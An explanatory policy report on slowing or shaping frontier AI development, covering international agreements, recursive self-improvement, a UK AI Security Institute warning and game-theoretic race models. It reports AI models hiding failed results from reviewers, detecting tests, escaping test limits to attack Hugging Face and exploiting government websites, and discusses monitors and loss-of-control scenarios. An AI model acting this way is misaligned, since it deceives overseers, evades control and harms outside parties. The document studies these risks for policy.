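# Whether to slow or shape AI development through international coordination, or let companies and countries proceed

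## What is being decided, and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and for years they alone set its pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the call, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

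As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may improve it. Governments must decide whether to set such limits, alone or together, or to let companies and countries continue as they are.

### The courses open to governments

The simplest option is to let companies set the pace. Each company then decides when to train and release its models, constrained only by its customers, staff and reputation. Amodei has long defended a version of this, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He also grants that commercial competition discourages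 such practices, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

A government can instead race, treating a lead in AI as a national interest. It helps its own developers and tries to hold back a rival's, for instance by restricting chip sales. A country that neither races nor reaches an agreement has to accept that a rival may build AI first. Even Amodei, who wants slower development, says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Others doubt the premise that rivals are racing. The news site Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, reported evidence that describing AI development as a race misrepresents China's priorities and leaves less room for cooperation.

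Lawmakers can also regulate the companies within their own reach. A national law takes less time than a treaty and needs no foreign government's consent, but it does nothing directly about a laboratory abroad. That gap is the main argument for agreeing limits internationally. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one such agreement. It would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave today's safe applications in use. (Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task.)

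A government can try several of these options in turn. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that the United States first pause its own AI research, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume its research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

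### Two senses of control

"Can AI be controlled?" can mean two things. The first is whether the people running an AI system can direct, correct and stop it. This is called controllability, and it is a technical matter. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The second is whether a government can make a company stop, and whether one state can get another to stop, which depends on law, inspection and leverage.

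Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. A state could license every data centre on its territory and still license a system that nobody knows how to correct. Even if a model followed every instruction, someone would still have to decide who gives it instructions.

Racing to build superintelligence first makes sense only if the winner can control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, argues in its *Summary* (2026) that even if the United States got there before every other country, power would end up with the models themselves. Someone who thinks developers can solve alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what they intend, has much less reason to accept that conclusion.

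An international deal depends on each party knowing that the others are keeping their word. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is pessimistic about this, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the inputs have many ordinary uses, and whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), is somewhat more hopeful about present conditions. Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, so rival states can probably see a large project coming, though the paper warns that this could change. The two accounts can both be right, because outsiders may detect a very large data centre without knowing what is running inside it.

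### Slowing and shaping

Slowing AI development means reducing how fast capabilities rise. One way to do this is a pause, which temporarily stops training or research above some level of capability. Another is pacing, which slows progress without stopping it. Shaping AI development means changing what companies build, which companies build it and under what checks. Safety tests, audits and security rules are forms of shaping.

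Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Three would shape AI development: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with almost as much access as employees. The other two would slow it, by setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development and by pacing the frontier as a whole. He also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so his position depends heavily on the difference between a pause and a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that began the series, defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm the work.

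In practice the categories overlap. A test that takes three months to pass is also a three-month delay, and a delay achieves little if nobody uses it for safety work. But the distinction shows where people who sound alike disagree. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown might be enough, and responds that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Lifland is right, no American law could provide enough time on its own.

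### How a frontier model is made

A developer starts with compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Governments can restrict who buys the chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in The Cairo Review, traces American export controls to the ideas that restricting hardware is a way to control AI and that Washington should exploit "choke point" technologies. MIRI considers chips a promising point of control because the supply chain is brittle, and expects the opportunity to shrink if the chain expands before controls are in place.

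The next stage is the training run. In pretraining, the chips process a very large body of text and other data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions improve. In later training, the model practises tasks and the program rewards success. According to the blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a supplier prepares this practice by hiring an expert in a field such as leveraged buyouts to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments. A rule at this stage could cap the compute used in a run or require safety work before the run begins.

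A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so rules on weights concern theft and publication. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them.

Staff often use a new model inside the company before the public sees it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked at a chart of OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher, which roughly quadrupled between July and late August 2026, and guessed that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A law that takes effect only at release would miss this period, when the model may already be helping to build the next one. A proposal on Willison's weblog addresses this internal use. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. According to the proposal, the frontier would then stay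 where it is "by definition", but a rival could use the leader's model to overtake it, which would move the frontier.

Release is the last step. If the company offers the model as an online service, it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, and a regulator can demand tests before release.

Few organisations can afford all this. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI and Meta also building large models. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Revenue pays for compute, which makes better models possible, and better models bring in more revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A newcomer has to catch up with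 companies growing this fast. Having so few companies makes regulation easier, because rules need to reach only a few firms in two countries, but those firms are also each other's closest rivals.

### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the present debate to that passage. The modern term, recursive self-improvement, refers to AI models building more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet.

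Some companies use a looser definition of recursive self-improvement that counts any contribution by AI to the next model, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains. Developers have been doing that for years by using one generation of models to write code for the next. A law against recursive self-improvement would therefore cover every developer under the loose definition and none under the strict one, so any workable speed limit needs a definition between the two.

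The industry has been moving along that range quickly. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. ABC News reported that in September Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining the company. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

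That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Salvaggio adds that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and that signs of acceleration help the share price. Physical and organisational constraints also limit acceleration. For example, Anthropic found that once Claude wrote code faster, human review of the code became the bottleneck.

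Even at the lower figures, there is a case for treating speed as a policy question. Passing laws, negotiating treaties and running many safety studies take calendar time that doesn't shrink when AI research speeds up. If AI progresses at twice the old pace, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after four years' worth of progress at the old rate, or nearly three years' worth if the pace is 1.4 times the old one. The pace may also increase further. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The worry Amodei put first in September was that AI-built AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but has said that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

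### Four published scenarios

Barnett and Scher instead divide the options by how the world's governments might respond as AI grows more powerful. In Light-Touch, private companies keep control of development and governments intervene little. In a US National Project, the US government races to build superintelligence, keeps the technology from rivals and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over every other state. In Threat of Sabotage, countries deter one another from developing AI beyond a dangerous level by threatening to wreck each other's projects. This requires security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see what the companies are doing.

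Barnett and Scher favour their last scenario, Off Switch and Halt. Countries would first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it for a halt that might last decades. Barnett and Scher argue that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on building the switch. They rate the four scenarios on the risks they most want to avoid, including "lock-in", a lasting bad outcome such as a global authoritarian regime.

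| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These scores are the two researchers' own judgements and depend mainly on how the scenarios are described. That favours the off switch, because its low scores assume the halt works. "Difficult to implement" is listed as a drawback but does not raise the risk scores. The halt might score quite differently if, for example, one state trained in secret. Someone less convinced that superintelligence would escape control would also score the first column differently, which would change much of the case against racing.

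The scheme has no separate category for ordinary national regulation, and it treats China mostly as a rival to the United States, rarely as a government facing the same choice. Barnett and Scher do expect the outcome to be a mix of their scenarios. In April 2026 MIRI still thought the Light-Touch scenario was closest to reality. By the end of autumn the White House had backed a voluntary accord with AI companies, kept its controls on chip sales to China and taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

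## Whether developers can control what they build: the UK AI Security Institute's warning

Barnett and Scher think a race is dangerous largely because they expect developers to lose control of what they build. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside Britain's science ministry, tests frontier models. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), gave the institute's own assessment in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. Burnham published the letter the next day, read parts of it to a parliamentary committee and used it to open his campaign for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI.

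### What the letter claims

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the institute's warning that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The warning would hold even if a model did what people asked nearly all the time, because developers still couldn't guarantee that it always would. They train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, then test it on a sample of situations and infer how it will act in the rest. When it misbehaves, they cannot look up the faulty rule, because the behaviour comes from an enormous number of learned weights. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the people building AI admit they can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it.

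The letter also says there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. The techniques might work on stronger models, but nobody has shown that they will.

De Zoete and Burnikell note that AI companies use AI to build their next models, which speeds up development and leaves less time to assess each one. As AI systems take on more of this work, people may also become less able to monitor them. The directors conclude that models could gain abilities faster than people learn to supervise and restrain them, and that significant harm could follow.

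They "remain highly uncertain" about this forecast, which applies only "on the current course", according to the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They also call it highly uncertain how far the automation of research will go, and whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham went further, saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes that remark to the letter, but in the transcript those are the prime minister's own words, spoken between two quotations.

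Even with a forecast this uncertain, a modest probability of danger is enough to justify incident reporting and outside testing, because they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. A long halt would impose a much greater burden, so justifying one requires further evidence or a judgement that the possible harm is enormous.

Some of that evidence concerns capability. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months. Task length almost triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five. The strongest models released since February are improving faster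 still.

A trend in task length measures what models can do, but gives little evidence about whether they will follow instructions. The institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra bears more directly on control. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test, though a model may behave the same whether or not it suspects one.

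### How much AI research AI already does

The letter cites figures from Anthropic and OpenAI to show that AI is already helping to build AI, though neither figure measures how quickly models improve. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting their shares.

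The Anthropic number comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains how it was calculated. Staff took about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger tree. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading", with a person still supervising, is one step below full autonomy, which no category reached. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

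Claude can lead a quarter of the research work without making the research as a whole much faster. Suppose the tasks it leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now take none. If the other 74% takes as long as before, the research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). METR's central estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, therefore implies gains elsewhere, probably in the larger body of work that people and Claude do together.

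OpenAI's figure measures an input. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) lists agent usage relative to labour costs under "Inputs" and treats code and experiments separately, as outputs. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that finds something. Usage is certainly heavy. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs.

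An earlier OpenAI statistic can be misread in a similar way. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure counts running time in eight-hour blocks and does not mean research has become three times faster.

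Results are more uneven than usage. In OpenAI's November tests, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference (running a trained model). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, says that the company has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up a system. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity. Anthropic's figures fit that expectation. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but its models don't appear to be improving eight times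 as fast.

AI is speeding up AI research substantially, and people still direct it. How well they can watch it is harder to judge. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that dangerous actions are rare, or that the monitor misses many of them. A second monitor flags around 100,000 transcripts a week after the event, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to a human reviewer.

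Outsiders have trouble settling the matter. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic made it redact had several plausible interpretations, so readers would find it hard to judge even if they saw all of it. Anthropic said it required the redactions because the details could speed up other developers. When Byrne raised this at the hearing, Burnham replied that even people in the labs were becoming worried about acceleration without guardrails.

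### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

The incident shows that a leading developer can fail to contain agents it already has. It also weakens the idea that a system gains only the access its owners give it. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government in September in a letter published as House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough and what rules require companies to report such events.

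The attack is weaker evidence about future systems. Amodei argues that agents with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage. That assumes misalignment stays constant as capability grows, which one incident cannot establish. More capable models might understand their instructions better and stray less often, or they might stray as often and hide it. Nor can we estimate how often such attacks happen without knowing how many similar agents ran without trouble. There has been at least one other disclosure, however. In October, Anthropic said that some of its own agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites, as Dhar and Sedoc (2026) recount in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*.

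### From poor control to slowing down

The institute's letter is a warning, and it takes several more steps to get from there to a policy of slowing AI. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Developers have no method that guarantees a model will act as they intend. (Widely accepted.)
2. AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. (Accepted, though the size of the effect is contested.)
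3. Misbehaviour that does little harm today would do far more in a much more capable system. (Contested.)
4. At the present pace, methods of control will fall behind capabilities. (Contested.)
5. With more time, developers would do the necessary safety work, and it would succeed. (Contested.)
6. Slowing would cost less than the harm it prevents, and would not simply hand the lead to a less careful developer. (Contested.)

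Therefore governments should slow the development of frontier AI.

Someone can accept everything in the letter and still reject the conclusion, because whether delay would help and what its downsides would be are separate questions. De Zoete and Burnikell support the claims about missing guarantees and faster development, and they lean towards thinking that control could fall behind.

The lack of a guarantee matters less than it may seem to. Engineers cannot guarantee that an aircraft will never crash, but people fly because the failure rate is low and well known. Frontier models have no known failure rate for the situations that matter most, where a system has a real opportunity to do serious damage, and developers can't safely create many of those situations to measure it. Unlike aircraft, models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

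An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field presses this last point in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that developers are losing the ability to see how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Further experiments would then reveal almost nothing new about unconstrained behaviour, and models would increasingly seem aligned whether or not they were. If that is right, slowing down would give developers more time to run tests that no longer work. The researcher welcomes outside oversight and international coordination but thinks that pacing alone will not limit the long-term risk enough. Amodei is far more hopeful about what developers could do with an extra year or two, because he thinks they can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong.

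The disagreement matters for policy because a temporary slowdown makes sense if extra time reliably produces better control. If it doesn't, the same fear is a reason for a much longer halt or a different way of building AI.

### The case that control is achievable

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks developers can get enough control without a perfect guarantee. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) sets out four steps. Developers train a system to follow instructions in situations where it could not do serious harm even if it tried. They check that it isn't behaving well there only to mislead them about how it will behave elsewhere. They study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until they can justifiably expect it to follow instructions where going rogue is a real option. Finally, they make sure their instructions rule out going rogue.

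Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives an AI strange motivations its makers did not choose, and that this becomes fatal once the AI is powerful enough. Carlsmith (2025) replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a system with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Developers need reliable behaviour across the situations a system will actually meet, rather than a full reproduction of human values, and they can also limit what the system is able to do.

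The check for faking looks like the weakest step, and models that can tell when they are being tested could undermine it. Carlsmith's larger hope is that reasonably safe AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. OpenAI gives the same reason for automating research. On this view, the acceleration that worries the institute would also speed up safety research, though perhaps less than it speeds up work on capabilities. An agent trying to make a model faster or better at mathematics soon gets a score, but no comparable score measures whether a model would behave well with real power. Automated safety research may therefore produce a lot of work that people struggle to check.

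Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of runaway AI progress. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Where mistakes can kill people, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

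Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A capable system has only the power it gets from money, access and permission. They expect businesses to grant these gradually, because a system that misreads its instructions will fail at small tasks long before anyone trusts it with large ones. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, with people using familiar tools such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs.

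Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. They worry that limits on who may develop AI concentrate the technology in a few organisations, where a single failure could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences around AI, for instance by helping software makers find flaws before attackers do, and have governments fund research and collect evidence about actual failures.

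Slow diffusion describes hospitals and factories well, but AI laboratories look quite different. They write their own tools, employ the people most willing to use them and need no regulator's approval to change how they do research. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads went from under 1% to 26% in six months. If the main danger begins inside a laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection at first. The Hugging Face attack is also a problem for the argument about power, because the agents reached systems that nobody had given them access to. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework does cover such attacks, since its resilience measures include better containment and stronger defences at the target.

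Misuse is the clearest reason to build resilience. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The AI may have done exactly what its users wanted in those attacks, in which case aligning it better with their wishes would not have stopped them. The British government's response is partly to build resilience. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the government's cyber security bill will tighten rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours.

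Dhar and Sedoc, both of New York University, share the institute's view of guarantees and call hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible. But they draw a different lesson, proposing laws and company monitoring aimed at how people use AI and the consequences of that use. They base this partly on years of building a system in which many AI agents, each with a simple job, together estimate the value of a company's shares. Rules on use suit a product like that, but they do less about an agent that causes harm during a laboratory test, before it has any users.

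### What would change minds

Supporters of slowing would have good reason to worry less if outside evaluators could reliably find faults that a developer had secretly planted in a model, even in models that recognise when they are being tested. A falling rate of serious incidents over several generations of more capable models would also be reassuring, provided the evaluators could see the records. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research kept rising but the company's models improved no faster than before, there would be less reason to fear runaway acceleration.

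People who trust careful engineering should worry if a newer model escapes containment that its developer strengthened after July. Carlsmith's plan would look much worse if AI proved far better at raising capabilities than at checking alignment. Anyone who expects bottlenecks to hold back progress would be troubled if evaluators with access to unredacted information found that it had gone well beyond double its old pace. The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be an AI system that gained substantial power nobody had granted it, and kept that power against competent defenders who had good AI of their own.

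## A mathematical model of a race between developers

A developer that knows its methods for controlling AI are poor may still hurry because it expects a rival to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this problem in a short exercise in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of the later formal work on AI races builds on the paper or challenges it.

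### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. An e of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an e of 1 means it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

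Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. Capability and safety share a scale, so d measures how much precaution the lead can pay for. If full precautions took five years, a lead of 0.2 would be one year. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The rival has two options:

- It can overtake. Starting d behind, it has to set its own safety just below s − d. It then wins, and expects a payoff of about s − d.
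- It can hold back. The leader wins and succeeds safely with probability s, so the rival expects s(1 − e).

The rival holds back if s − d is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the most the leader can afford is

s = min(1, d/e)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two. It is the leader's best case, because a rival that cuts its precautions further than its own interests require can force the leader lower still.

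| Case | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Lead doubled | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity reduced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| Lead and enmity both doubled | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

At the starting point, overtaking and holding back are each worth 0.2 to the rival (for holding back, 0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 and holding back 0.3, so the rival would overtake.

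The two policies that governments argue over correspond to doubling the lead and reducing enmity. Countries restrict chip sales to increase their lead, d, which Amodei puts at no more than about a year for the United States. Negotiation is meant to reduce enmity, e, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing that by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

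The two policies can work against each other, since only the ratio of d to e matters. An embargo that doubled both the lead and the hostility would leave the risk at 60%. Enmity is also hard to reduce through diplomacy when a government expects its rival to use AI to dominate it. And a longer lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses the extra time for precautions. The leader in the model always does, because it would lose everything in a disaster. A company that would bear only part of the harm might keep its lead and skip the precautions.

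### More teams and more information

To calculate average risks, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and teams gain little by skimping on safety. Raising μ always lowers the risk, and when μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. With μ and e both at 1 and all capabilities public, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

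*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk, in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. This is an argument for merging projects, which conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about leaving AI to a few organisations.

The effect of information surprised the three researchers. These are the risks for two teams under their formulas:

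| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, than when they have that information. Without it, they all choose the same safety level, one suited to an average race. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows it can take few precautions without losing its lead. At maximum enmity, a capability lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk of disaster.

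Developers can't return to ignorance, though, since anyone can compare released models. In practice, they must often choose between private and public knowledge, and the table shows that either can be safer. Armstrong and colleagues advise teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and otherwise to keep their knowledge private. They add that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

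The effect of transparency rules on safety depends on what they reveal. In this model, the information is about how strong each team is. Teams choose their level of safety only once, so no team can promise to be careful, prove it and wait for the other to do the same. Telling a company that its rival is two months behind could make both less careful, while showing each that the other has run the tests it promised could make both more careful. An inspector who checks the tests will probably also learn something about capability, so a rule would have to limit what the inspector passes on.

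### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

People who think nobody can stop a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

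In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side does best by holding back if the other also holds back. The payoffs here come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a side that broke it would cut its own payoff from 10 to 2. Mutual racing is stable too, since neither side wants to be the only one to stop.

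*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, shows how to calculate how much trust each developer needs in the other to hold back. Let p be developer A's estimate of the chance that developer B holds back. In the assurance game, holding back is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 3p + 1, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

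Verification therefore serves a different purpose in each game. In an assurance game it only has to raise p above the threshold, so inspectors can miss some violations. The worse the race would be compared with mutual restraint, the more they can miss. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 11% to 50%.

In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if cheating is punished. Suppose a state caught racing loses 2 points. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth an average of 4 points minus twice the chance of being caught, which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint only if that chance is above one half. Repeating the game can also provide the punishment, because a side that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate in later rounds. Askell and colleagues note that this can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game, but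 they warn that very rapid AI progress might leave no time for repetition.

Their list of things that favour cooperation follows from the same calculation: more trust, a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a larger shared loss if everyone cheats. A fine for skipping safety tests, for example, reduces the gain from cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. A government that races because it distrusts its rival may therefore cause that rival to race.

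### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. In response, Katzke and Futerman argue that if two assumptions behind such a race are both true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state in front. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

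The leader might provoke a war. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Better security gives rivals more reason to strike, because it stops them from keeping pace by stealing the model's weights.

The leader might also lose control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires capabilities to rise very fast, because slow progress would give other countries time to catch up. Such a fast rise leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign armies.

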